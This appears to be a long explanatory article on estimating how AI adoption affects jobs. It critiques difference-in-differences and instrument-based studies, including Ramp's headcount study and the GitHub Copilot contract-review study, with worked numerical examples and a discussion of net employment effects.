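Choosing the wrong start date can hide an effect. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Output, measured in proposed code changes, barely moved at the announcement. It rose by about 12 percent when each developer started using the tools, and then kept rising. Measuring everyone from the announcement date would have blurred that jump, because some developers had started months earlier and others started months later. A company that counts new jobs from the day of its press release makes the same mistake.

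Researchers usually measure the gap in logarithms. Suppose adopters grow from 100 people in month −1 to 112 in month 12, while the comparison firms grow from 100 to 107. The gap is

ln(112/100) − ln(107/100) = 0.046 log points,

and e^0.046 − 1 = 4.7 percent. The adopters have 4.7 percent more staff than they would have had if they had grown like the comparison firms.

On the graph, the gaps before month 0 should stay close to zero. If they start below zero, climb steadily to month 0 and keep climbing at the same pace, the adopters were already growing faster and AI probably changed little. A sudden jump in month 0 is also suspicious, because firms need time to learn a tool and recruit people. A real effect would more likely appear some months later, but so would hiring that follows a new investment or a big contract.

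### Three firms that adopt in different years

For a long time, economists usually estimated such effects with a single regression:

headcount = (firm effect) + (year effect) + βD + ε,

where D is 0 before a firm adopts and 1 afterwards, and β is meant to be the average effect of adoption. This can go badly wrong when firms adopt at different times and the effect grows.

Three invented firms each employ 1,000 people and would stay at 1,000 without AI. AI adds 10 jobs in the year a firm adopts it, 30 by the next year and 60 by the year after that.

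| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, adopts in year 2 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,030 | 1,060 |
| Firm B, adopts in year 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,030 |
| Firm C, adopts in year 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,010 |

AI added jobs at every firm in every year after adoption, 25 on average. The regression gives β = −3.

The trouble is clearest in year 4. Firm C adopts and adds 10 jobs. A and B have already adopted, so their D does not change that year and the regression uses them as comparison firms. But their own gains are still growing, by 30 jobs at A and 20 at B, and next to them C seems to have lost jobs. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences? (2022)*, a survey of the methods, uses the word "forbidden" for comparisons with firms that have already adopted. Working through the algebra, β is a weighted sum of the six true effects, and the weight on A's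 60 jobs in year 4 is −0.3:

β = 0.5(10) + 0.1(30) − 0.3(60) + 0.4(10) + 0(30) + 0.3(10) = −3.

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid this by estimating a separate effect for each group of firms that adopt at the same time. In the version that uses later adopters as the comparison, the effect in period t for firms that adopt in period g is

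effect(g, t) = (adopters' change from g − 1 to t) − (change from g − 1 to t at firms that have not adopted by t).

Comparing firm A with B and C gives an effect of 10 jobs in year 2, and comparing it with C alone gives 30 in year 3. Comparing firm B with C gives 10 in year 3. The analyst then averages the effects by time since adoption, which correctly yields 10 jobs in the first year and 30 in the second. The method can't estimate A's effect of 60 jobs in year 4, because every firm has adopted AI by then. Since fewer comparison firms remain as more firms adopt, estimates far from the adoption date tend to rely on few of them.

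A study that uses the older regression isn't necessarily wrong. *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull, 2026) used AI agents to rerun 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers with newer methods. With an estimator like Callaway and Sant'Anna's, the sign changed in 14.9 percent of comparisons, and the difference was also statistically significant in only 3.9 percent. The newer estimator's standard errors were 40 percent larger on average. He and colleagues estimated that output rose about 22 percent using a regression with an effect for each calendar month. With Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, the estimate fell to about 18 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

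The newer estimator corrects the weights but not selection bias. When Callaway and Sant'Anna used it to study how American minimum-wage rises affected teenage employment, they tested the assumption that employment would have followed parallel trends across states without the rises. They rejected it and advised caution about the result.

### What the Ramp and Revelio study found

The main estimates exclude the 15,926 firms in the study that never adopted AI. Kharazian and colleagues compared the 5,633 adopters only with later adopters in the same spending group, and adjusted for sector. The ranges in the table are 95 percent intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

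| Average gap in staff, months 0 to 24 | Heaviest-spending third | Other adopters |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | +10.2% (5.5 to 15.0) | −0.6% (−3.7 to 2.6) |
| Entry-level staff | +12.0% (5.6 to 18.8) | −1.7% (−5.1 to 1.8) |
| All staff, information sector only | +13.4% (1.2 to 27.1) | −2.8% (−10.8 to 6.0) |
| All staff, compared with never-adopters | +12.6% (9.3 to 15.9) | +6.5% (4.2 to 8.8) |

The 10.2 percent gap is an average over the whole period. The gap was 0.3 percent in the month of adoption, 7 percent after six months, 21 percent after a year, 32 percent after 18 months and 57 percent after 24 months, though the last figure has a wide margin of error. The average is much lower than the later figures, probably because the data cover more firms in the early months after adoption, which gives those months more weight.

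Kharazian and colleagues think the slow start reflects a learning curve. The size of the later gaps is harder to explain. At a firm of 27 people, a 57 percent gap is about 15 extra staff. At the group's average salary, they would cost roughly $1.9 million a year, while the AI bill started at around $900 a month. In Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, a public letter about the study, Kharazian suggests that AI lowers the fixed cost of things like building software, so small firms can take on work they couldn't afford before. That could be true of some firms, but the study has no data on revenue, and Kharazian and colleagues say the mechanism is unresolved.

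Retellings of the result also play down its main qualification, that the 10 percent gain holds only for heavy spenders. The letter says "Companies that use AI grow their headcount 10%" before adding this qualification. A brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, attributes the 10 percent to firms that adopted enterprise AI and says that the heaviest spenders drove it. Averaged over all 5,633 adopters, the gain is about 2.6 percent per firm.

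Counting workers instead of firms also changes the result, because the heavy spenders had only about 44,000 employees in total before adoption, while the other adopters had about 768,000. Applying the estimates to those totals gives about 4,500 extra jobs at the heavy spenders and 4,600 fewer at the rest. The estimated loss could easily be due to chance, since its range runs from 28,000 fewer jobs to 20,000 more. The calculation is also rough, because the study averages over firms. Even so, it leaves open whether AI adopters as a whole ended up with more staff or fewer.

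The entry-level result is weaker than the headline suggests. Entry-level workers' share of staff rose by 1.15 percentage points at the heavy spenders, with a standard error of 0.58, which only just passes the usual test of significance. The letter attributes the rise to these firms wanting people who know how to use AI, but this is a guess because Revelio's data record seniority and job title, not skill with AI.

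### Were the heavy spenders going to grow anyway?

The median heavy spender grew by 8.9 percent in the year before it adopted AI, compared with 5.4 percent for other adopters and 1.6 percent for firms that never adopted it. Adopters were larger on average than never-adopters, but the heavy spenders were much smaller, so size doesn't obviously explain their result. Kharazian and colleagues try to address the difference in prior growth by comparing adopters with firms that adopted later, which is a good but incomplete solution. Lighter spenders seem to gain 6.5 percent when compared with never-adopters, but that gain disappears when they are compared with later adopters.

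For the heavy spenders, the same change only lowers the estimate from 12.6 to 10.2 percent. Either most of their gain is real, or the later adopters are a worse match for them. The data from before adoption give some support to the second explanation. In 3 of the 11 earlier months, the gap between heavy spenders and their comparison firms was statistically different from zero. If the two groups had followed parallel trends, we would expect about 0.5 such months on average. Errors in neighbouring months tend to be correlated, so three could still be chance, but the lighter spenders had none.

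The study sorts firms into heavy and light spenders by intensity, which is a firm's average monthly AI spending in the first three months after adoption divided by its headcount in the month before adoption. A separate problem is that a firm planning to expand may buy more AI from the start. Kharazian and colleagues chose this measure of intensity because it tracks the use of advanced tools such as coding agents, falls close to adoption, and uses a headcount that AI can't have affected.

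But the headcount used to calculate AI spending per employee is also the starting point for measuring growth, and it comes from online profiles. Suppose a firm has 27 people and Revelio's data show only 20 of them. An AI bill of $900 a month then looks like $45 a head instead of $33, which may put the firm in the heavy group. When the missing profiles appear, its headcount seems to grow by 35 percent. Revelio's reweighting can't correct an error at one firm. A simple test would be to sort firms by spending per employee using their headcount from a year earlier. Kharazian and colleagues also tried other measures of intensity, including total spending and the number of AI vendors. Publishing the headcount results for those would help show how much depends on the measure they chose.

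New funding is probably the most serious rival explanation. A start-up that raises money can buy AI and hire people in the same month without one causing the other. Venture capital backed 34 percent of adopters and 9.5 percent of firms that never adopted AI, and Kharazian's letter says that who funded a firm predicts its AI use better than its sector does. If one in four heavy spenders adopted AI just after raising money, none of the comparison firms raised any, and the money increased staff by 40 percent on average, there would be a 10 percent staffing gap even if AI had no effect.

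Kharazian and colleagues don't directly address this. They left out extra controls because adding them had barely improved the match before adoption, but funding that arrives with the AI purchase wouldn't affect that match. The data for a better test exist. According to *Is AI taking software jobs or should we blame the Fed*, Hong-Yi TuYe of MIT matched Revelio headcounts to the funding rounds of more than 3,000 start-ups from the Y Combinator programme. Start-ups that raised money after ChatGPT's release went on to hire more slowly than those that had raised money earlier, and the drop was among junior engineers. The same matching could show how many of Ramp's heavy spenders had just raised money. Researchers who studied GitHub's coding assistant instead used the dates of software contracts.

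Firms can also leave the sample. A month counts only if the firm spends at least $5,000 through Ramp and has at least five employees. A start-up that adopts AI and then shrinks to four people drops out, so the later months overrepresent survivors and make AI's effect on jobs look better than it is. The comparison firms must also have survived long enough to adopt AI, which makes the effect look worse. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

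The sector results have more than one possible explanation. Information, which includes software and internet companies, is the only sector with a statistically significant gain. Kharazian and colleagues argue that AI is most mature in software work, so gains should appear there first. But fast-growing start-ups are also common in this sector. Some of them sell AI products, and the study counts spending on rented AI chips and on running models as adoption. A company with a popular chatbot buys more of both as its sales grow, so growth may be driving its AI spending rather than the other way around. For heavy spenders among industrial, trade and logistics firms, the estimate is −0.5 percent, with a range from about −9 to +8 percent, so a manufacturer can't cite the study to support a claim about its own hiring.

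### Why flat pre-trends don't prove the assumption

Callaway and Sant'Anna call the parallel-trends assumption "fundamentally untestable" because it concerns how adopters would have grown after adoption without AI. Similar growth among adopters and non-adopters in the months before adoption is only indirect evidence for it. A funding round in the month of adoption would not show up in those earlier months, even if it caused the later hiring.

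The econometrician Jonathan Roth has also warned that such tests often have little power to detect a real difference in growth before adoption. Suppose adopters are growing 4 points a year faster than the comparison firms, and each monthly estimate has a margin of error of 6 points. A year before adoption the gap is about 4 points, so the test will usually miss it. Two years after adoption, the same drift has added about 8 points to the apparent effect of AI.

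Publishing only the estimates that pass a pre-trend test biases them, and can exaggerate the effect when trends really differ, according to moderndid's software guide, *Honest DiD Sensitivity Analysis*. This happens because the gaps before and after adoption are measured from the same base month. If the adopters' headcount in month −1 happens to be too low in the data, the earlier months look closer to the base and the pre-trend shrinks. The later months look further above the base, so the same error also enlarges the effect.

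### How large a violation would erase the result

*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) presents a method for finding how far trends could depart from parallel before the conclusion fails. One version assumes that after adoption, any change in the gap between adopters and other firms that AI didn't cause is at most M times the largest period-to-period change before adoption. Another version extends the earlier trend in a straight line and allows its slope to change by a limited amount each period. In both, the breakdown value is the lowest limit at which the confidence interval includes zero.

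*HonestDiD*, the software for the method, includes an example on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Some states expanded it in 2014. With M = 1, the estimated rise in insurance coverage among low-income childless adults that year is between 1.7 and 7.2 percentage points. With M = 1.5 the lower end is 0.9, and with M = 2 it is just below zero. So the finding of a rise holds unless other differences between the states became about twice as large as the largest one before the expansion.

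The invented firm of 10,000 people needs the same treatment. It grew by 10 percent after deploying AI while similar firms grew by 6 percent, which left 400 jobs. Suppose that it had already been growing 2 points faster than those firms in the year before. If that lead had continued without AI, the firm would have grown by 8 percent, and the estimate is

(11,000 − 10,000) − (6% + 2%) × 10,000 = 1,000 − 800 = 200 jobs.

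With M = 1, the firm could have been anywhere from 2 points ahead of the other firms to 2 points behind them without AI, so AI could account for 200 to 600 jobs. The breakdown value is M = 2, because a 4-point lead without AI would explain the firm's entire observed lead. These estimates don't count any jobs lost at the firm's rivals.

Kharazian and colleagues don't report a breakdown value, but a rough one is easy to work out. If s is the largest monthly step in the gap before adoption, then without allowing for sampling error

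breakdown M = effect ÷ (number of monthly steps × s).

The heavy spenders' gap after 12 months is 0.188 log points, and there are 13 steps from month −1 to month 12. If s is 0.005, or about half a percent, the breakdown value is 2.9. If s is 0.015, the breakdown value is just under 1, and the result is fragile. Accounting for sampling error would lower both values. A checker could estimate s from the study's graph, but it would be better to ask Ramp for the monthly estimates and run the full calculation.

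If steady earlier growth explained the whole gap, the heavy spenders would have been pulling ahead of later adopters by about 1.4 percent a month before they bought any AI. A lead that large would be hard to miss in the graph, and the median heavy spender was growing by only 8.9 percent a year in total. Earlier growth therefore probably explains only part of the gap. Something that began at about the time of adoption could explain the rest, and the main candidates are AI and new funding.

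### Adding staff while cutting freelancers

Five months before the June study, another Ramp study found firms replacing human work with AI. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) looked at firms that were already paying for freelancers through marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022, grouped them by the share of their spending that went to these marketplaces, and followed each group before and after ChatGPT's release. That release is the event date for every firm, so early adopters' growing gains can't distort the comparison as they did with the three firms.

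By the third quarter of 2025, the firms that had relied most on freelancers had cut the freelance share of their spending by 15 percentage points more than the firms that had relied on them least, and had raised the AI share by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that the most reliant firms spent about $0.03 more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelancers, though the two changes in shares imply about $0.05. For the group with the next-highest reliance on freelancers, the estimate was $0.30.

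The study has its own pre-trend problem, which Stevens acknowledges. The most exposed firms were spending significantly more on freelancers at the end of 2021, so the decline may have begun before ChatGPT. Sorting firms by freelance spending in a single quarter also makes a later fall likely, even if AI has no effect. A firm that hired a dozen freelancers for one project in spring 2022 would be in the top group, and its spending would drop when the project ended.

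Across the whole sample, the share of spending going to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to AI providers rose from zero to 2.85 percent, according to Ramp's *AI's first substitution*. AI's share rose more than five times as much as the freelance share fell, so most of the money for AI must have come from somewhere other than freelancers' fees.

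The two studies can both be right, since one counts employees and the other counts purchases of outside work. Freelance marketplaces made up such a small share of spending that cutting them could hardly offset a 10 percent rise in staff. At some firms, though, part of the rise may be freelance work moved onto the payroll. Ramp has both sets of payments, so it could check whether the heavy spenders in the June study also dropped their freelancers.

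## Using software contract dates to separate AI's effect from firm growth

Ramp's heavy spenders chose when to buy AI, and some of them probably bought it because they were about to expand. A better test needs firms whose purchase date had little to do with their plans to expand. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found such firms among the customers of GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary whose platform companies use to store, review and release code. Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and the study uses GitHub's sales records.

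### How a contract review leads to a purchase

In January 2023, GitHub began selling its business customers an AI assistant called Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types and answers questions about the firm's existing code. Before that date, all 5,414 firms in the study were using GitHub's platform, which is not itself an AI tool. They are large multinationals that average 8,284 employees and together employ 38 percent of the US programming workforce.

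Programmers at firms like these can't install a new tool on their own. Legal, security and purchasing staff have to approve it, and a manager who wants a single product has to bring them all together. They already meet about once a year to review the firm's GitHub contract, which is a convenient time to buy Copilot. Raymond and Dillon used the date of each firm's first review after Copilot's launch, as GitHub's records showed it in December 2022. A firm due for review in February 2023 had this opportunity nine months before a firm due in November. The date usually follows from when the firm first signed with GitHub, years before Copilot existed, so it shouldn't depend on how many programmers the firm wanted to hire in 2023. It is therefore a candidate instrument for Copilot adoption.

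The dates did affect purchases. In the months before a review, a steady 4 percent or so of the firms without Copilot bought it each month, so firms don't seem to have bought early because a review was near. The rate then jumped in the month of the review. Six months after their reviews, firms were 8.6 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and after twelve months the gap was 19.3 points. The dates are also a much stronger instrument than distance from Arkansas was in the Walmart study, with an F-statistic of 30.7, compared with 4.2 for the version of the distance instrument that did better on manufacturing.

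### Getting from 7.6 percent to 29 percent

Raymond and Dillon also looked at hiring for eight kinds of technical job, from software engineer to cybersecurity engineer. It hardly changed in the first few months after a review, but by the twelfth month it was 7.6 percent lower than at firms still waiting.

That figure averages over all reviewed firms, including many that would have bought Copilot anyway and many that didn't buy it. If reviews affect hiring only through Copilot, the fall at firms that adopted it because of the review is the reduced form divided by the first stage, as in the Walmart studies. Dividing 7.6 percent by 0.20 gives 38 percent, but the published figure is 29 percent. The table shows where the difference comes from.

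| | Monthly data, month 12 | Quarterly data, quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a review on technical hiring, in log points | −0.079 | −0.073 |
| Effect of a review on the share of firms with Copilot | 0.193 | 0.215 |
| The first divided by the second | −0.409 | −0.340 |
| Change in hiring at firms that adopted because of the review | −34% | −29% |

Part of the gap comes from units. The division has to be done in log points, and a large fall in log points is a smaller fall in percent. A change of −0.409 multiplies hiring by e^−0.409 = 0.66, a fall of 34 percent. The rest of the gap comes from the data. The 7.6 percent is a monthly estimate, but the 29 percent in the paper's abstract comes from a separate quarterly analysis, in which the review had a slightly smaller effect on hiring and a larger one on adoption. The quarterly estimates imply that technical hires per firm fall from about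 55 a quarter to about 51 at a typical reviewed firm and 39 at a firm that adopted because of its review.

The 29 percent estimate has a very wide margin of error, which the abstract omits. Its 95 percent interval runs from 61 percent fewer hires to 9 percent more, so it includes no effect. The monthly effect of a review is statistically significant only in the eleventh and twelfth months. In the tenth, it was a fall of 3.7 percent. In a July presentation of the study, Raymond and Dillon reported a 36 percent fall with an interval from 3 to 65 percent, based on monthly data and a nearly identical sample. Reviews probably slowed hiring, but the study provides little evidence about how much Copilot slowed it at the firms that adopted it.

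### Fewer hires without layoffs

Twelve months after a review, departures of technical staff, including both resignations and dismissals, were 2.9 percent higher. That difference could easily be chance, and the interval around the estimate rules out a rise of more than about 12 percent.

Technical headcount was 1.6 percent lower, with a margin of about 3.5 percent either way. Raymond and Dillon argue that this is the drop slower hiring would produce. The average firm has 823 technical workers and hires 17.7 a month, so 7.6 percent fewer hires would mean 16 fewer over a year, or 2 percent of the technical staff. But this assumes that hiring slowed by the full 7.6 percent from the first month, while their own monthly estimates show the fall growing over time. Adding up those estimates gives about 7 fewer hires, or 0.9 percent. A gap that small wouldn't show in headcount within a year, so a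 company can truthfully report a stable workforce after deploying AI even if it has cut its hiring.

Job adverts are weaker evidence than they first appear. Open technical vacancies were 14 percent lower four quarters after a review, and firms took about as long to fill them as before. Raymond and Dillon interpret this as lower demand for workers. But vacancies were already 7 percent lower in the quarter before the review, and neither difference is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The time adverts stayed open was also already drifting up before the review.

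### Which hires disappeared

To find out where the fall was, Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read descriptions of technical jobs that began between 2018 and 2022 and estimate how much of each job was coding. Software engineers scored 47 percent. Design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and products, scored 5 percent. (People can rewrite old job descriptions on their profiles, so some of the text may date from after Copilot's launch.)

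Hiring fell among junior staff in code-heavy roles, but it did not fall significantly more in code-heavy roles as a whole or among junior staff as a whole. The estimates for junior hiring were negative in all four of the roles with the most coding and positive in all four with the least. The difference between the two groups is more than three times its standard error, so it is the study's best-supported result and is much better supported than the 29 percent figure.

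Among firms that adopted because of the review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent, with an interval from a 72 percent drop to a 1 percent rise. Raymond and Dillon describe hiring of experienced software engineers as unaffected, but the interval for that estimate runs from a 56 percent drop to a 64 percent rise, so a large change in either direction is possible. They also estimate that the share of junior technical recruits entering code-heavy roles fell from 72 to 52 percent.

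Firms became choosier when hiring experienced software engineers. The share of these recruits with a graduate degree rose by 4.7 percentage points after a review, and on average they had finished their first degree 1.3 years earlier than previous recruits. Many profiles don't list a degree or its date, so these results depend on who fills in those details. A company that counts only its senior AI hires would miss the junior posts it had stopped filling.

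### Could the reviews have changed hiring in some other way?

Firms also change how many licences they hold for GitHub's platform when they review their contracts, not just whether they use Copilot. Before 2023, the share of firms that bought more platform licences rose from about 10 to 40 percent in the two months around a review, and the share that gave some up rose from 4 to 14 percent. If a review also prompts managers to reconsider how many programmers they need, hiring could fall even if nobody buys any AI, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

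Raymond and Dillon tested this by moving each firm's review date back a year, when the business version of Copilot wasn't yet on sale. They found no significant effect on technical hiring. But the test covers only the two quarters after the placebo review date, because Copilot launched after that, and the real slowdown appeared mainly in the third and fourth quarters. At two quarters, the placebo estimate is a fall of 3.2 percent and the real estimate a fall of 4.9 percent, each with a margin of 5 to 6 points. The placebo result is therefore compatible with no effect, but also with one as large as the real estimate.

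They also examined the hiring of accountants, which a general hiring freeze or a company-wide chatbot would probably affect but a coding assistant wouldn't. Accountant hiring was about 3.6 percent higher four quarters after a review, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the July version, the margin of error was narrow enough to rule out a fall as large as the one in technical hiring. That version also used financial and investment analysts as a placebo. The estimate for them was almost exactly zero, but its margin of error was just wide enough to include such a fall.

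These tests are evidence against a company-wide freeze, but they can't detect a cut limited to the IT department. Hiring of systems and infrastructure engineers is a better check for that, because their employers probably pay them from similar budgets but they write less code. Their hiring was about 5 percent higher after a review, and the interval excludes a 7 percent fall. An IT cut could have spared these engineers and affected junior programmers, but Copilot is a simpler explanation.

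Prices are a smaller worry. GitHub may have raised a customer's bill at the review or offered a discount to firms that took Copilot, but the cost of a software licence is tiny next to a programmer's salary. Two other possibilities are harder to dismiss:

- **Other AI tools.** Once a firm's lawyers and security staff have approved one AI product, the next may get through more easily. Copilot was the only AI product that GitHub's sales team sold, but a firm could have gone on to buy a chatbot from someone else. The estimate would then credit Copilot with the combined effect.
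- **Expectations.** A sales pitch might convince managers that AI will soon do junior work, and they might stop hiring juniors whether or not they buy Copilot. Raymond and Dillon acknowledge that they can't separate real productivity gains from managers' beliefs about them.

By twelve months after a 2023 review, any firm on an annual cycle has had its own first review, so the month-twelve estimate relies on comparison firms whose contracts run for more than a year. There are probably few of these, since the average cycle is 12.1 months with a standard deviation of 2. Raymond and Dillon show that firms with reviews in the first half of 2023 resembled all those with later reviews, but this doesn't establish that the firms with long contracts followed the same trend.

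The one clear difference the researchers found between early and late firms was size. GitHub's sales staff earned commission on contract value and approached the biggest customers early in the year, so firms with early reviews tend to be larger. Allowing small, medium and large firms to follow separate hiring trends barely changed the results, but three size groups are a coarse adjustment for firms ranging from a few hundred staff to hundreds of thousands.

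### Which firms and which AI

The 29 percent estimate applies to firms that bought Copilot because a review made it easy and would otherwise have bought it later. These firms make up about a fifth of the sample. The estimate doesn't cover enthusiastic firms that bought Copilot at once or firms that never wanted it.

The share of the fall in hiring that Copilot explains depends heavily on how far the estimate extends to other firms. Average technical hiring per firm fell from 55.3 a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. Raymond and Dillon calculate that Copilot explains 19 percent of this drop if it reduced hiring only at firms that adopted because of a review, and 51 percent if every adopter responded the same way. The instrument provides no evidence on the other adopters, so it can't help choose between these figures. Technical hiring had begun to fall in March 2022, as interest rates rose, ten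 months before Copilot went on sale to businesses.

The study also covers an older kind of AI. Its data end in June 2025, and most of the estimated effects fall in 2023 and 2024, when Copilot mainly completed lines of code and answered questions in a chat window. The agents of late 2026 can carry out a whole engineering task with little supervision. They could cut junior hiring further or begin to replace experienced staff, but they could also make enough new projects affordable that firms hire again. Neither companies deploying agents today nor their critics can use the 29 percent as a forecast.

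### Why Ramp's firms grew while GitHub's customers hired less

The Ramp and Copilot studies both use workforce data from Revelio, so the source of that data can't explain why one found staff growth and the other found less hiring.

| | Kharazian and colleagues, heavy spenders | Raymond and Dillon |
|---|---|---|
| Average staff | 27 | 8,284 |
| Adoption | At least $100 a month on any AI, for three months | First Copilot licence |
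| Data end | February 2026 | June 2025 |
| Comparison | Firms that adopt later | Firms still waiting for a review |
| Engineers | Headcount up 7.3% | Technical hiring down 29%, headcount unclear |
| Junior engineers | Headcount up 6.3% | Software engineer hiring down 40% |

The last two rows show that Ramp's heavy spenders added engineers, including entry-level ones. This rules out the explanation that Copilot, a tool for programmers, cut technical jobs while AI in general added jobs only in areas such as sales or administration. The gain in engineers is small, about half a person at an average heavy spender (7.3 percent of 7.7 engineers), but it has the opposite sign from the Copilot result.

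The difference between hiring and headcount matters more. Suppose a firm with 1,000 engineers loses 20 a month and hires 30. If it cuts hiring to 25, a study of hiring would report a 17 percent decline, while a study of headcount would still report growth of 5 engineers a month. But this can't explain the whole disagreement. After a year, Ramp's heavy spenders had a headcount gap of 21 percent over similar firms, which would be hard to reach without hiring more people than those firms did.

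The two studies' headcount estimates may not conflict. Dividing the 1.6 percent fall in technical headcount by the 19.3-point rise in adoption implies a fall of about 8 percent at firms that adopted because of a review. A rough interval, which ignores uncertainty in the adoption figure, runs from 23 percent fewer technical staff to 11 percent more, and so includes Ramp's 7.3 percent gain for engineers.

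Selection is the explanation with the most direct evidence. When Raymond and Dillon compared firms before and after they bought Copilot, without using the review dates, adoption was associated with 1.8 percent more technical staff and about 5 percent less hiring. When they compared eventual adopters with other firms before and after ChatGPT's release, the adopters had about 7 percent more technical staff and 10 percent less hiring. The adopters had recruited heavily in 2021 and kept those people, then slowed their hiring more sharply than other firms, so their extra headcount was left over from the earlier boom. When the review dates are used as an instrument, the headcount gain disappears. Similarly, the simple Walmart regressions showed a gain in retail jobs, which became a loss with the distance instrument.

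Other studies also suggest that adopters differ from the start. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records to show that American listed companies with its enterprise product are larger and more valuable than others and spend more heavily on research. *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, a study of the same tool without an instrument, links adoption to a 3 to 5 percent higher monthly probability of hiring software engineers, mostly because of entry-level hires. It measures whether a firm hired any engineers, while Raymond and Dillon's main estimate is of how many, but the two studies' results for junior staff still have opposite signs. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) questions Ramp's result because such large growth followed such small spending.

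This evidence does not prove that selection produced Ramp's 10 percent. Ramp's comparison with later adopters removes some of the selection bias, and the GitHub evidence covers large firms whose hiring followed the 2021 technology boom.

Firm size could also explain a real difference. A start-up with eight engineers may have a long list of products it can't afford to build, so cheaper coding lets it build more of them and hire. The average firm in the Copilot study, a 47-year-old multinational, is more likely to have a fixed budget and a set list of projects. Raymond and Dillon suggest that smaller and younger firms may expand more, but nobody has tested this directly. Ramp's lighter spenders, which averaged 193 staff, had no gain, but they differed from the heavy spenders in both size and spending. Ramp could separate the two by publishing results for small and large firms with similar spending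 per head.

Ramp's data also include coding agents and run eight months longer. I think selection explains a good part of the disagreement, and firm size may explain some of the rest. A company with thousands of staff that cites Ramp's 10 percent is relying on evidence from very different firms.

### Other instruments for AI and robots

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) uses growth in AI staff at the firms a company usually hires from to predict that company's own AI use. If the insurer United Health often hires from the retailer Target, and Target takes on more AI specialists, some of them will probably move to United Health and bring their skills. Kharazian and colleagues describe these links as university hiring networks, but the February 2025 version of Hampole and colleagues' paper builds them from moves between employers, excluding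 moves by AI specialists.

With this instrument, Hampole and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the exposure of an occupation's tasks to AI cut that occupation's share of the firm's staff by about 14 percent. Firms that used AI also became more productive and grew, so the overall effect on employment was small. The data end in 2023, so they mostly cover AI from before chatbots.

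The instrument's main weakness is that firms that hire from each other often share an industry or a city. A boom in that industry can raise AI hiring at one firm and sales at another, which breaks the exclusion restriction. The estimated effect of AI on firm growth was much larger with the instrument than without it, although correcting for selection should make the estimate smaller if fast-growing firms are the ones that adopt AI. Errors in counting AI staff could explain the increase, because they pull the estimate without the instrument towards zero, but so could shared booms that the instrument fails to remove.

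Economists who study industrial robots, including Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, have used the number of robots an industry installed in Europe to predict how many it will install in the United States. They reason that European factories respond to better robots and not to conditions in American towns. But a worldwide slump in an industry, or a surge of cheap imports, would affect both places at once. The method suits chatbots poorly because people in most countries could start using ChatGPT within months of each other, and American firms were among the earliest buyers. Adoption abroad would therefore mostly follow the same events as adoption in the United States.

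Contract dates may be easier to reuse. Software companies keep selling new AI products through contracts that customers signed earlier, so a researcher could repeat the Copilot study for agents. The contract has to predate the product, because a firm that already uses AI may move its next review to suit its plans, so Raymond and Dillon used only the first review after the launch. The method also depends on slow purchasing. The founder of a 27-person company can buy a subscription with a credit card at any time, so a review date would hardly affect when the company adopts AI. The method therefore couldn't settle whether Ramp's small firms grew because of AI. Only the vendor and its customers know the contract dates, but a checker who doubts a large company's claim can ask it when the relevant contract came up for renewal, who set that date, and whether hiring changed after earlier renewals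 that involved no AI.

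## From jobs at adopting firms to jobs in the whole economy

Even with exact contract dates, a study of the firms that bought AI can estimate only how it changed employment at those firms. Claims that AI creates jobs are usually about a town, an industry or a country, where AI can reduce total employment even if it increases employment at the adopting firms, or the reverse.

Two invented firms, A and B, share a market. Each fills 100,000 orders a year with 1,000 people. Firm A deploys AI, needs a fifth fewer people per order, cuts its prices and takes 40,000 orders from B:

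A: 140,000 orders × 0.008 people per order = 1,120 people

B: 60,000 orders × 0.010 people per order = 600 people

Firm A can truthfully report 120 new jobs, and a flawless study of A would confirm them, yet the two firms together employ 280 fewer people than before. If the total number of orders stays the same, employment has to fall, because A now needs fewer people for its old work and takes orders from a firm that needed more people to fill them. Lower prices could attract new customers, but A would have to fill another 35,000 orders, a 17.5 percent increase in the whole market, to bring the two firms back to 2,000 jobs.

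### The four parts of a net figure

The net jobs in a stated area and period are the sum of four changes, each measured against what would have happened without the deployment:

net jobs = adopters' change + rivals' change + suppliers' change + change from lower prices and new spending.

A company's payroll records show only the change in its own jobs. Its rivals usually lose jobs because it takes some of their business. Its suppliers can gain or lose jobs, since it may buy more computing power and less work from freelancers or call centres. Jobs elsewhere in the economy increase when customers save money and spend it on other things, and decrease when people who lose their jobs spend less.

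The invented firm of 10,000 people still needs the rivals' part. It claimed 1,000 jobs, the comparison with similar firms left 400, and allowing for its earlier lead over them left 200. Suppose AI brought it $60 million a year in extra sales, and half of that came from customers who left its rivals. If the rivals have sales of $200,000 per employee and cut staff in proportion, they lose $30 million ÷ $200,000 = 150 jobs, so the net gain is

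200 − 150 = 50 jobs.

A checker should therefore ask the company what share of its new sales came from competitors' customers. If the share were two thirds instead of half, the net gain would be zero. The figure of 50 also leaves out suppliers and new spending, whose effects can't be measured from the firm's own records.

### When the comparison firms are the losing rivals

That calculation assumes that the firms in the comparison group are not the ones losing customers. If they are, their 6 percent growth is too low a benchmark. Suppose they employed 15,000 people between them. The 150 lost jobs are 1 percent of that, so without their rival's AI they would have grown by 7 percent. Adding the invented firm's 2-point lead gives 9 percent, and its own gain is only

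(11,000 − 10,000) − (7% + 2%) × 10,000 = 100 jobs.

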